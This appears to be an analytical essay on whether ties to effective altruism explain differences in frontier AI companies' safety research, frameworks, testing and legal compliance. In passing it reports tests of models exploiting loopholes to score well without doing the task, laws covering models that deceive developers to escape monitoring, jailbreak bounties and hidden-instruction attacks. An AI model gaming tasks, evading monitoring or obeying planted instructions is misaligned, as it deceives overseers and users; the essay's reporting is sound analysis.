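In 2025, Amazon published a test report on Nova Premier, then its most capable model. The report covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, the three risks in Amazon's framework. Amazon used automated tests, attacks by experts, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. It concluded that Nova Premier was safe to release.

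The seven developers' choice of methods compares well with the leaders'. None of the nine companies in the 2026 index reported an uplift trial for the main model it was graded on, an omission that one of the Institute's reviewers called "a big threat vector". Anthropic had run such trials for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7. The Frontier Model Forum, to which six of the seven developers belong, helped pay for an independent trial in a real laboratory. The trial compared novices who could use language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet.

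The result is less informative because Nova Premier was well behind the best models of its time and was unlikely to come near a threshold. Ergo, Amazon's much stronger successor, would be a better test of what the company does when the answer is uncertain.

Microsoft's conduct is harder to judge because the company wrote a complete framework before it had a frontier model to apply it to. The index has no grades for either company, so neither can be compared with Meta on that measure.

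### Who checks the tests?

Meta used more outside testers for Muse Spark than Anthropic did for Opus 4.7. Apollo Research looked for deception, Irregular tested hacking, and SecureBio was one of four organisations that worked on biological risks. Scale AI and Handshake AI tested whether the model resisted harmful requests and jailbreaks. But Scale AI is hardly an outsider, since Meta bought 49% of it in 2025 and hired its chief executive. Meta has not said whether it has financial ties to the others or whether they may publish freely.

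OpenAI used Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular too, along with American and British government institutes, and Apollo also tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Apollo and SecureBio have both received money from Open Philanthropy. Meta can therefore buy tests from much the same evaluators as the high-tie developers without having strong ties of its own. Its risk assessment is weaker evidence about what a company does without effective altruism, because some of the movement's influence reaches Meta through its suppliers.

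Meta did better than OpenAI on the timing of outside tests. According to the evidence the Institute collected, Meta's tests finished before employees began to use the model widely, while OpenAI's finished afterwards. The timing matters because a model that writes code inside a company could do damage before its public release. In its summary, the Institute overlooks Meta's answer and describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the timing.

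OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their evaluators, though both say payment never depends on the findings. The government institutes and METR have no financial ties to OpenAI. Outside evaluators test the models, but the Institute found no company that had hired outside experts to check the company's own dangerous-capability tests and its interpretation of them.

Rewards for members of the public who find weaknesses show a clearer contrast.

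| Developer | Highest listed reward | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $35,000 | Jailbreaks that make its models help with biological weapons, among other weaknesses |
| OpenAI | $25,000 | A single jailbreak that defeats all of its biological safety questions |
| Google | $20,000 | AI vulnerabilities and abuse, including "rogue actions" by its products |
| Meta | $30,000 | Privacy and security problems |
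| xAI | $20,000 | Ordinary security problems; unsafe model behaviour doesn't qualify |

The high-tie developers all pay for at least some evidence that a model can be made to behave dangerously, while xAI explicitly excludes such evidence. The Institute credits Meta with rewards that cover catastrophic risks, but its own detailed evidence describes a scheme limited to privacy and security.

### Weakened promises

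Companies with ties to effective altruism have also weakened their frameworks. The Institute's reviewers judge that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism because the company had set the example. It used to promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. In the policy that took effect in February 2026, it separated what it will do itself from more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. It would now consider a pause in light of what competitors were doing.

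Anthropic may now partly justify a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what competitors' models already pose. The case for this is that a careful company achieves little by stopping if less careful ones carry on, and may lose its influence over them. The weakness appears when every company reasons the same way. Suppose that each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is

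1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Yet each company can truthfully say that it adds less than seven percentage points to the danger from the other four, since 0.9⁴ × 0.1 is about 6.6%. To guard against overuse of this argument, Anthropic requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve any decision in which marginal risk plays a major part.

OpenAI's version lets it relax its safeguards in response to the risks from other companies' models. OpenAI must announce the change, show that the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other companies'. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind has effectively dropped the pause terms in its earlier frameworks.

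Meta's original framework stated that if a model reached the critical level and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". Under the 2026 version, Meta would instead continue development with safeguards. The new framework is stricter in other ways. It covers loss of control, which the original did not. A model can now reach the critical level if further development could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, whereas the original test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" one.

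Amazon and xAI had no such promise to weaken, because neither had set conditions for halting development when METR compared the frameworks. Microsoft had set conditions, and if it has kept them, its written commitment to stop is now firmer than Anthropic's. That commitment has also been easier to keep, because Microsoft spent most of that time without a model that might have required it to stop.

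These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, under which companies were to promise not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel nevertheless raised the grade for Anthropic's framework from C+ to B-, so it seems to reward detail and outside review as well as firm promises. Microsoft's framework might rank first if the only criterion were a company's willingness to stop.

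### Holding back a model

Decisions to delay or restrict a release are better evidence of a company's conduct than a framework, because the company gives something up when it makes them. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software and could write programs to exploit them. Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release without tight restrictions, and the public got a version with extra safeguards only in June 2026.

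Meta has also held back a model. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He was suggesting that the industry had no need to slow down, so he had a reason to present the delay as proof that companies can regulate themselves. Meta may also have delayed the model because it didn't work well enough, since the company was still trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. But a delay makes catching up harder, so if safety was the main reason, Meta was willing to act on a risk even without strong ties to effective altruism.

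## Did safety output change when ties or outside pressures changed?

OpenAI lost two directors with links to effective altruism in November 2023 and many of its best-known safety researchers over the following year. It still published more research on extreme risks in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Meta continues to have few ties to effective altruism, but its safety score rose in 2026 while xAI's fell.

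Comparing Anthropic with Meta mixes the effect of ties with the effects of everything else that separates them. When one company's ties change, its country and line of business mostly stay the same, so they can't explain a change in its research. In the notation used earlier, where *Y* is extreme-risk output and *c* is the effect of ties,

change in *Y* = *c* × (change in ties) + *d* × (change in outside pressure) + other changes

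where *d* is the effect of pressures such as new laws. The other changes can still be large. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and has several thousand now, so even its size was far from fixed.

### OpenAI after the board crisis

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, then left the board. So did Tasha McCauley, a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, have no established tie to effective altruism.

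A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that a breakdown of trust caused it, not worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. If so, OpenAI lost these ties for reasons that had little to do with its safety research, which roughly meets the condition for a natural experiment. Toner disputes part of this account, saying that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

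OpenAI lost researchers later. In July 2023 it had created a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI divided the remaining members among other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised 20%.

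Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned a month before Leike, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the risks of very capable AI had left. That October, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. In February 2026 it closed Mission Alignment, a small team that explained the company's mission to staff and the public.

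These departures are weaker evidence about cause than the change of directors. Leike resigned because he thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, so his resignation cannot have caused the neglect he complained of. The end of Superalignment also did not clearly remove ties to effective altruism. Leike had at most a weak tie, through a past fellowship at an Oxford institute that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, and Sutskever has no established tie.

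The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with two items of extreme-risk research in 2023, 12 in 2024, nine in 2025 and five in the first five months of 2026, a rate of 12 a year. The total was lowest in 2023, when OpenAI still had both directors for most of the year and the Superalignment team for half of it.

The rise from two to 12 is unlikely to be due to chance. If 14 papers fell at random into two years, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. But an earlier edition of the index counted only seven items for 2024, and a split of two and seven would not be unusual. Some of the rise may therefore come from what the compilers decided to include.

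Research also takes months to write up, so a team's papers can appear after the team has disbanded. In June and July 2024, after Leike had resigned, OpenAI published three studies he co-authored. One broke a model's activations down into patterns that people can interpret, another trained a model to find mistakes in code, and the third trained a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one could check. The 2024 total therefore includes work by both the old team and its successors, so later years are a better measure of the successors' output.

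OpenAI's total fell from 12 to nine between 2024 and 2025, but two years with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about two-thirds of the time. A change that affected the whole industry would also affect other companies, so the table subtracts each other company's change over the same period from OpenAI's.

| Comparison company | Its change, 2024 to 2025 | OpenAI's change minus its change |
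|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +9 | −12 |
| Google DeepMind | −2 | −1 |
| Meta | −4 | +1 |

OpenAI appears to have lost as many as 12 papers or even to have made a gain, depending on the comparison. The loss looks large next to Anthropic's output partly because Anthropic hired some of the people who left OpenAI. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, and John Schulman, who took over OpenAI's alignment work from him, left for Anthropic that August. Each paper a researcher publishes at Anthropic instead of OpenAI widens the gap between the companies by two, although the total stays the same. Together the two companies published 23 items in 2024 and 29 in 2025.

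Google DeepMind is a fairer comparison because it had no similar break in its ties. Compared with Google DeepMind, OpenAI published about one fewer paper than expected, which is too small a difference to mean anything. Safety may still have become less important inside OpenAI, because the company grew so much that nine papers in 2025 probably took a smaller share of its staff and computing power than nine would have in 2023.

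OpenAI also replaced the people who left. In its answers to the Institute's 2026 survey, it named Johannes Heidecke as head of safety systems and Mia Glaese as head of alignment. Neither has an established tie to effective altruism. Their groups study interpretability, oversight, dangerous capabilities and models that scheme against their developers, so the research topics have changed much less than the leadership.

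Some of the researchers stayed too. Leo Gao was first author of the 2024 interpretability study and of OpenAI's 2025 study of models whose weights are mostly zero. OpenAI staff still mentor junior researchers in MATS alongside staff from Anthropic. OpenAI's ties to effective altruism therefore weakened much more on its board than among its researchers. Perhaps directors' ties have little effect on how many papers a company publishes, or perhaps researchers' ties are what matter and enough of those survived. OpenAI's record is consistent with either explanation, but it is evidence against the idea that its research depended on having effective altruists on the board.

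People worried about safety also influenced OpenAI by leaving and speaking publicly, an effect that a count of papers doesn't capture. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, with their shares in the company at stake. It dropped this practice after public protests in 2024 and later published a policy on how staff can raise concerns. The Institute now scores that policy at 5.4 out of 10, close to Anthropic's 5.7.

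### Meta rises and xAI falls

Meta rose from sixth of eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index to fourth of nine in the July 2026 edition, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The table shows their overall scores and their grades in areas other than frameworks and risk assessment.

| | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
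| Overall score | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Current harms | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ | C | D |

The change in rank makes Meta's improvement look bigger than it was. In December, only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth. Both xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai then fell below 0.9, so Meta would have moved up to fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10. Meta gained 0.22 points, less than the usual gap between one grade and the next, while xAI's score fell by more than twice that amount.

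Neither company's grade changed in existential safety, the category that includes research papers. Meta gained most in information sharing and also improved in its framework, tests and governance, but its grade for current harms fell. The current harms category added measures of serious incidents and military use, which makes its grades harder to compare. Two reviewers also left the panel and one joined.

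The index gives companies credit for answering its survey, and it also uses their answers as evidence on matters such as whistleblowing. Meta didn't answer in 2025 but did in 2026, while xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the growing number of replies "shows that they care". That may be true of Meta, but answering the survey is also an easy way for any company to improve its grade.

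Meta published five extreme-risk papers in 2024, one in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026. It created its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, almost certainly after the 2025 paper appeared. Meta therefore published six papers in the 18 months before the change and three in the 11 months after it, or about four a year before and just over three a year after. With so few papers, the difference is too small to show that output changed.

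### Why did Meta improve?

New leaders are one possible reason. The Future of Life Institute noticed more emphasis on catastrophic risks at Meta after the company's 2025 reorganisation. Before joining Meta, Alexandr Wang had argued that rogue actors could use superintelligence to make biological weapons, and Yann LeCun, the company's best-known sceptic, has left. Wang has also argued for caution on commercial grounds, saying that people won't trust Meta with a personal AI that knows them intimately unless it behaves responsibly.

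New staff probably mattered as well, because the tests and the long report on Muse Spark required work that the recruits from Scale AI and Google DeepMind already knew how to do.

Of the possible causes, the evidence is strongest for the law. California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. Meta told the Institute that it was developing a way for staff to report such dangers, and it used the same phrase, which it is unlikely to have come up with independently. Meta's new framework also promises to send the authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, as the law requires.

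The law doesn't explain everything Meta did. In its framework, Meta also promises a public document on how its models should behave, including whether they accept being shut down, but it had not published the document by June 2026. The company also hasn't become more welcoming to critics in every way. It obtained a ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

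### What changed at xAI?

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of roughly $250 billion, and Jimmy Ba and several other researchers left that month. xAI did not answer the survey the Institute sent out on 20 April, the first time it had failed to respond since the survey's original edition.

The merger and the departures happened too close together to separate their effects. The merger also changed less than the legal documents suggest, because Elon Musk controlled both companies. The departures seem the more likely explanation for the missing survey response, because whoever could answer its 35 questions about safety testing, internal controls and whistleblowing may have left.

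Other disclosures had already slowed. xAI is one of two companies in the index that publish their system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. When the Institute collected its evidence, xAI had last updated its published prompts in December 2025, and its safety framework dated from August 2025.

Ties to effective altruism may also have weakened at xAI, if Dan Hendrycks has stopped advising it. But a part-time adviser's departure would be a small change compared with the loss of safety staff. The paper count cannot show whether either change reduced safety output, because it was already zero when xAI had an adviser from the movement and more safety staff.

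### What the laws require

New rules on frontier AI apply to companies whether or not they have ties to effective altruism. The rules require companies to write safety frameworks, report on their models and warn promptly when something goes wrong.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | August 2025 | January 2027 |
| Status | Binding | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the binding AI Act | Binding |
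| Safety framework | Public | Sent to the EU's AI Office | Public |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Research papers | Not required | Not required | Not required |

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework. All seven companies or their owners earn far more than that, though outsiders can't easily tell whether all of Microsoft's and Amazon's models pass the computing threshold. A covered company must follow its own framework and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A violation can cost it up to $1 million, a small sum for any of the seven.

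The California and New York laws require companies to report certain incidents, including deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. Companies must also report when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. A worrying test result does not necessarily count as an incident. OpenAI told the Institute that it has no written rule requiring it to notify an outside authority when a test shows that a model exceeds the company's own limit for acceptable risk.

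Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole EU Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign. It must still obey the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way.

Signing the Code doesn't seem to predict what a company does next, since xAI's safety score fell after it signed and Meta's rose after it refused. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes a wider comparison, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. Signatories tended to score slightly higher on disclosure about their models. But companies that already disclose a lot have less to lose by signing, so the Code may not have caused the difference.

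The average score in that index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, even as companies were preparing for the new rules. The researchers had added harder questions and new companies, so some of the fall comes from the change in method. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon in between. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and this commercial demand can evidently produce more openness than Anthropic's concern about catastrophe. However, the index measures disclosure about training data, computing power and use, not research on extreme risks.

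### Did the laws change what companies published?

All seven companies had a safety framework before SB 53 took effect. The law's main effect is to make breaking a framework an offence, which gives companies a reason to write more detailed procedures. Anthropic, for example, now has a second framework written to comply with the Californian and European rules.

The California law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since they can't break a promise they have removed. Soon after the law took effect, Anthropic and Meta weakened their promises to pause, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened theirs before the governor signed the bill. Competition between the companies explains all four cases, so the law was at most an additional reason for Anthropic and Meta.

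The laws could raise or lower the number of research papers. A company that must test its models needs people who can design tests, and some of those people will want to publish. But if they put their results in the required model reports, the results won't count as papers, because the Institute's list leaves out model cards.

The publication counts so far are not enough to tell whether safety output changed in response to outside pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published 39 extreme-risk items in 2025 and 23 in the first five months of 2026, compared with about 16 expected at the 2025 rate. A rise at least that large would happen by chance about one time in eight, and the people compiling the list behind these counts changed in mid-2025. Work on most of the early 2026 papers also began before SB 53 took effect.

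The law has coincided with very different results at the two low-tie companies in the index. Meta had the staff to respond to it, while xAI had lost much of its safety team. Illinois's SB 315 would go further than California's law by requiring independent audits, which would make it harder for a company to meet its duties with documents alone. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while a trade association that represents Google and Meta opposed it. The audits would check only whether a company manages the risks of its own models, so a company could pass without publishing any research that others can use.

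## Is it effective altruism, Western location or something else?

Western location explains little of the gap in safety output. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Western developers with few ties to effective altruism score about the same as Chinese developers, and both groups score far below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three have ties to effective altruism, but they also began with a concern about AI risk, and the evidence can barely separate these two explanations for their lead.

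### Western location

The table divides the index's nine developers into three groups. The French company Mistral is in the middle group because it has no well-known tie to effective altruism, though journalists have had little reason to look for one.

| Group | Overall scores | Mean | Extreme-risk papers, 2023–May 2026 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-tie | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 | 2.32 | 46, 28, 40 | 38 |
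| Other Western | Meta 1.32, xAI 0.65, Mistral 0.33 | 0.77 | 9, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Chinese | Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 | 0.74 | 0, 4, 0 | 1.3 |

The simple model *Y* = *a* + *bW* + *cE* splits a developer's output into a Chinese baseline, an addition for Western location and an addition for ties. With the overall score as *Y*, the group means give

*a* = 0.74

*b* = 0.77 − 0.74 = 0.03

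*c* = 2.32 − 0.77 = 1.55

With papers as *Y*, *b* is 1.7 and *c* is 35. On both measures, the difference associated with ties to effective altruism is at least 20 times that associated with location. But *c* is the difference between two groups of Western companies, so it includes the effect of anything else that distinguishes the top three.

Mistral's very low score makes *b* smaller. Without it, the mean for the other Western developers rises to 0.99 and *b* to about 0.25, a little less than the step from one grade to the next. The December 2025 edition did not cover Mistral. The Institute's scores in that edition averaged 2.35 for the high-tie developers, 1.14 for Meta and xAI, and 1.04 for the three Chinese companies, so *b* was about 0.1 and *c* about 1.2.

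The two lower groups nearly tie overall, but the Western developers did better on risk assessment and the Chinese developers did better on current harms. Converting the letter grades to numbers gives Meta, xAI and Mistral an average of 0.67 for risk assessment, while all three Chinese developers have zero. For current harms, the Western three average 0.23 and the Chinese three 1.37. The Institute's reviewers marked xAI down over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors, and Meta over a $375 million jury finding about children's safety. They thought Alibaba's models did better than expected on safety benchmarks.

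Current harms are less relevant to extreme-risk research than the other five domains, where the high-tie developers average 2.19, the other Western ones 0.60 and the Chinese ones 0.32. Location then accounts for 0.28 points and ties for 1.59, so location matters somewhat more than the overall scores suggest, but still much less than whatever distinguishes the top three.

The count of papers may miss Chinese work. Zach Stein-Perlman's original list did not include the three Chinese developers, and the Institute's staff added entries for them later. ETO, which defines safety research much more broadly, counts 125 English-language articles from Alibaba from 2019 to 2024, one more than from Meta. It also counts 162 from Tencent and 76 from Baidu, two companies that are not in the index. Articles in Chinese would add to all three totals.

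However, missing Chinese papers would make location look more important than it is. If the compilers found more of them, the Chinese mean would rise and *b* would fall, perhaps below zero. The estimate of *c* would stay the same because it is based only on Western companies.

The absence of Microsoft and Amazon could matter more. If Microsoft had 20 eligible papers and Amazon five, the mean for the other Western developers would rise from 3 to 6.8, *b* would be 5.5 and *c* about 31. The two companies would need 86 papers between them to bring that mean up to half the high-tie figure.

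Location could also affect what companies do through government regulation. The Institute's reviewers attributed the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. Because no leading Chinese developer has strong ties to effective altruism, the model must rely on the assumption that such ties would add as much in China as in the West.

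### Could the split be due to chance?

A permutation test measures how surprising the ranking would be if ties were unrelated to the number of papers. It keeps each company's paper count fixed and goes through every way of assigning the "high-tie" labels.

The five Western developers in the narrow count, leaving out Mistral, have 46, 40, 28, 9 and 0 papers. There are

5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

ways to give three of them the label, and only one puts it on the three companies with the most papers. The observed split would therefore arise by chance one time in 10. With Microsoft and Amazon there would be seven companies and 35 ways to assign the labels. If both have fewer than 28 eligible papers, the probability falls to 1 in 35, or about 3%. If one of them ranked just above OpenAI, two arrangements would fit the ranking at least as well as the real one, and the probability would be 2 in 35, or nearly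 6%.

With five companies, the result cannot be lower than 1 in 10, however large the gap. If Meta had 27 papers instead of nine, the result would still be 1 in 10. This result is weak evidence mainly because there are so few companies.

Even a probability of 1 in 35 would not show that ties to effective altruism cause safety research. The test only addresses chance, and any other trait that only the same three companies share would give the same probability. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also the only three founded partly to reduce the risks of AI, if xAI doesn't qualify.

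The result also depends on which developers count as high-tie. xAI's ties were arguably as strong as Google DeepMind's in 2023. If xAI counts as high-tie, the four high-tie developers average 28.5 papers, compared with Meta's nine. The gap would be even wider if xAI were the only low-tie developer, so two of the five possible arrangements give a difference at least as large as the real one. This raises the probability of such a difference arising by chance from 10% to 40%.

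The companies are also not independent cases, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought their ties and research interests with them. Counting the two as one leaves four cases and six possible arrangements, so a perfect split would occur by chance one time in six.

### What else do the three companies share?

The table shows how closely ties overlap with other traits that might lead a company to publish more on extreme risks.

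| Developer | Ties to effective altruism | Founded partly over AI risk | At the frontier | Lives mainly on closed models | Established research culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Strong, now weaker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Moderate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Weak | Partly | Close | Partly | No |
| Meta | Very weak | No | Close | No | Yes |
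| Microsoft | None established | No | Not yet shown | No | Yes |
| Amazon | None established | No | About a generation behind | No | Yes |

**Founding mission** is the hardest trait to separate from ties to effective altruism, because every company with strong ties was founded with a concern about AI. xAI is a partial test of whether such a concern is enough without strong ties. Elon Musk had warned about AI for years, and from April 2023 to May 2024 the company was legally a benefit corporation, whose purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It published no extreme-risk research in those 13 months or afterwards.

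The Institute grades companies on their legal structure because a formal duty to the public could protect safety work from pressure for profit. But Google DeepMind has 40 papers even though it is part of an ordinary for-profit company. A stated purpose is evidently neither enough to produce the research nor necessary for it. Founders with a less formal mission could still make a difference by hiring safety researchers and giving them time to work.

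Effective altruism may sometimes influence safety research by shaping a company's mission. If Dario Amodei's involvement in the movement made him more worried about AI, and this led him to found Anthropic, then comparing only companies with the same mission would miss part of the movement's effect. But the movement as such cannot have inspired DeepMind's mission, because the company was founded in 2010, before effective altruism had its name.

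**Position at the frontier** gives a company models with dangerous abilities and a reason to study them, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will publish safety research. xAI's models have been close enough to the frontier for the Institute to include the company, yet it has no papers. In 2023 OpenAI had the strongest model, GPT-4, and published two eligible items, while Anthropic, whose models were weaker, published seven. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve interpretability methods without the largest models. Microsoft and Amazon could therefore have done such work before they trained large models of their own.

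**Dependence on closed models** could matter because a company that sells access to a model stays responsible for how the model behaves, while much of the responsibility for an open model passes to whoever runs it. Anthropic and OpenAI fit this explanation well, but Google DeepMind does not, because its parent company earns most of its revenue from advertising. xAI sells access to Grok but publishes no safety research, so selling access to a closed model is not enough to make a company publish it.

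The explanation fits model behaviour better. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests in which Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, measured how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's best models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

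On this test, Google DeepMind's results are closer to xAI's than to those of the other developers with strong ties to effective altruism. This may be because Anthropic and OpenAI depend more on selling models that write code, and their customers quickly notice when a model fakes its results. The comparison is a little unfair to Google because it uses Flash, Google's cheaper line. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting instructions hidden in a document or web page.

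**Research culture** is easier to separate from effective altruism, because Meta and Microsoft have published research for many years without strong ties to the movement. Yet Meta has only nine papers on extreme risks, a third of OpenAI's total. Research culture may explain why Meta has more than xAI, but not why it has far fewer than OpenAI.

**Publication policy** and ties to effective altruism can't be separated as explanations, because outsiders don't know what research each company withholds. Delaney and colleagues say companies may withhold safety research because it could help competitors build better models, give foreign governments useful information or show attackers how to get round a defence, or because nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. They expect companies to withhold work on resisting attacks more often than work on interpretability.

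A company's choice of topic can change how many papers it publishes, even if it does the same amount of research. Suppose two companies each complete 20 projects. One works on interpretability and publishes 90% of them, or 18 papers, while the other works on defences and publishes 40%, or eight papers.

Ties could also affect publication directly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) lists sharing ideas on forums among the informal habits of the community around effective altruism and AI safety. If people bring that habit to a company, the company may publish more of the work it already does. By contrast, Z.ai told the Institute that it has an unpublished strategy for existential risk and that it looks for abnormal activity in its staff's use of its models, neither of which adds to its count of papers.

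### Which came first?

A company's safety research can be a cause of its ties to effective altruism as well as a result of them. Delaney and colleagues expect a good reputation for safety to help a company recruit, and think impressive interpretability work appeals especially to technical staff. People in the movement who want to work on AI risk will apply to companies that already do such research. Those who are hired then do more of it, which attracts others from the movement.

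The early history shows both directions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper with Dario Amodei as first author, set out a technical programme for the field. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), it covered five problems:

- avoiding harmful side effects;
- preventing an AI system from exploiting flaws in its reward;
- supervising systems when people can check only some of their work;
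- letting a system explore without doing damage;
- keeping it reliable when conditions change.

The paper appeared about nine months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, so the grant did not create the programme. But Amodei, who was at Google when he wrote it, already had a personal tie to effective altruism, having signed the movement's giving pledge six years earlier.

Anthropic's history is less helpful, because there is no earlier Anthropic without ties to compare it with.

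A better test would compare individual researchers' work before and after they join a company. If someone publishes four alignment papers a year at a university and still publishes four after moving to Anthropic, the move raises the company's total but not the world's. If she publishes eight a year at Anthropic, or changes topic when she arrives, the company has changed her research. Even that would not show that ties to effective altruism caused the change, because Anthropic also offers more computing power than most universities.

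Timing is harder to study when people change how they describe themselves. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a trend in which people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. A count based on labels would show falling ties even if the same people stayed in the same jobs with the same beliefs. If their research continued, the label would seem to have no effect, even though the movement might have led them into the work.

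### Practices that spread

If low-tie developers adopt what the high-tie ones invent, the gap between them understates the effect of ties. If a fraction *s* of the true effect reaches the low-tie companies, then

observed gap = *c* × (1 − *s*)

If the true effect were 50 papers and *s* were 0.3, the observed gap would be 35. For safety frameworks, *s* seems close to 1 when the measure is simply whether a company has one, because people near effective altruism proposed the idea and all seven developers now have a framework. On that measure, ties would appear to have no effect.

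New staff and outside evaluators also spread safety practices between developers, so effective altruism may have contributed to Meta's improvement in the 2026 index, even though Meta itself has almost no ties to the movement.

Business partnerships can widen the gap instead. Microsoft and Amazon sell models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can leave some of the research to those companies. If Microsoft leaves OpenAI a paper it would otherwise have written alone, the low-tie total falls, and if OpenAI then writes the paper, the high-tie total rises. The published counts don't show whether this effect is larger than the one that narrows the gap.

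Shared rules will probably make some comparisons less useful. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Once they have all done so, having an auditor won't be evidence of a company's own attitude to safety. Location may then matter more for audits than ties to effective altruism, since the White House has little power over Z.ai or DeepSeek.

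Industry standards may already have a similar effect. The members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 transparency index all finished in the middle, as Exame notes, while xAI, which is not a member, was near the bottom. This would fit with members learning from each other. But companies that care about disclosure may also be more willing to join, and IBM came first without being a member.

### The case for effective altruism

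Some of the people who attribute the most influence over AI research to effective altruism dislike its effects. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022) argues that the movement's ideology is driving the field's research agenda and fuelling a race to spread harmful systems. *Mind the Gap!* says more neutrally that the movement has heavily influenced the direction of safety research.

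*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) gives the most detailed account of how this might work. It examines how career advice steers people towards AI safety and how web forums introduce them to each other and to the main ideas. It also examines how forecasts give them a reason to hurry, and how research papers and prize competitions show which problems the community values.

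A company that recruits from the effective altruism community gets researchers who would choose to work on extreme risks without being told to. This would explain why Meta has published so little on the subject despite having plenty of money and capable researchers. It would also explain why xAI, which had a worried founder but only one well-known adviser from the community, has published nothing.

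Effective altruists have tried to steer research in other fields too. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare the movement's work on AI safety, neglected tropical diseases and cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. In all three they find ambitions to direct what researchers study, though people within the movement disagree about how. If effective altruists try to do this wherever they work, their influence on AI companies is less likely to be a side effect of those companies' own interests.

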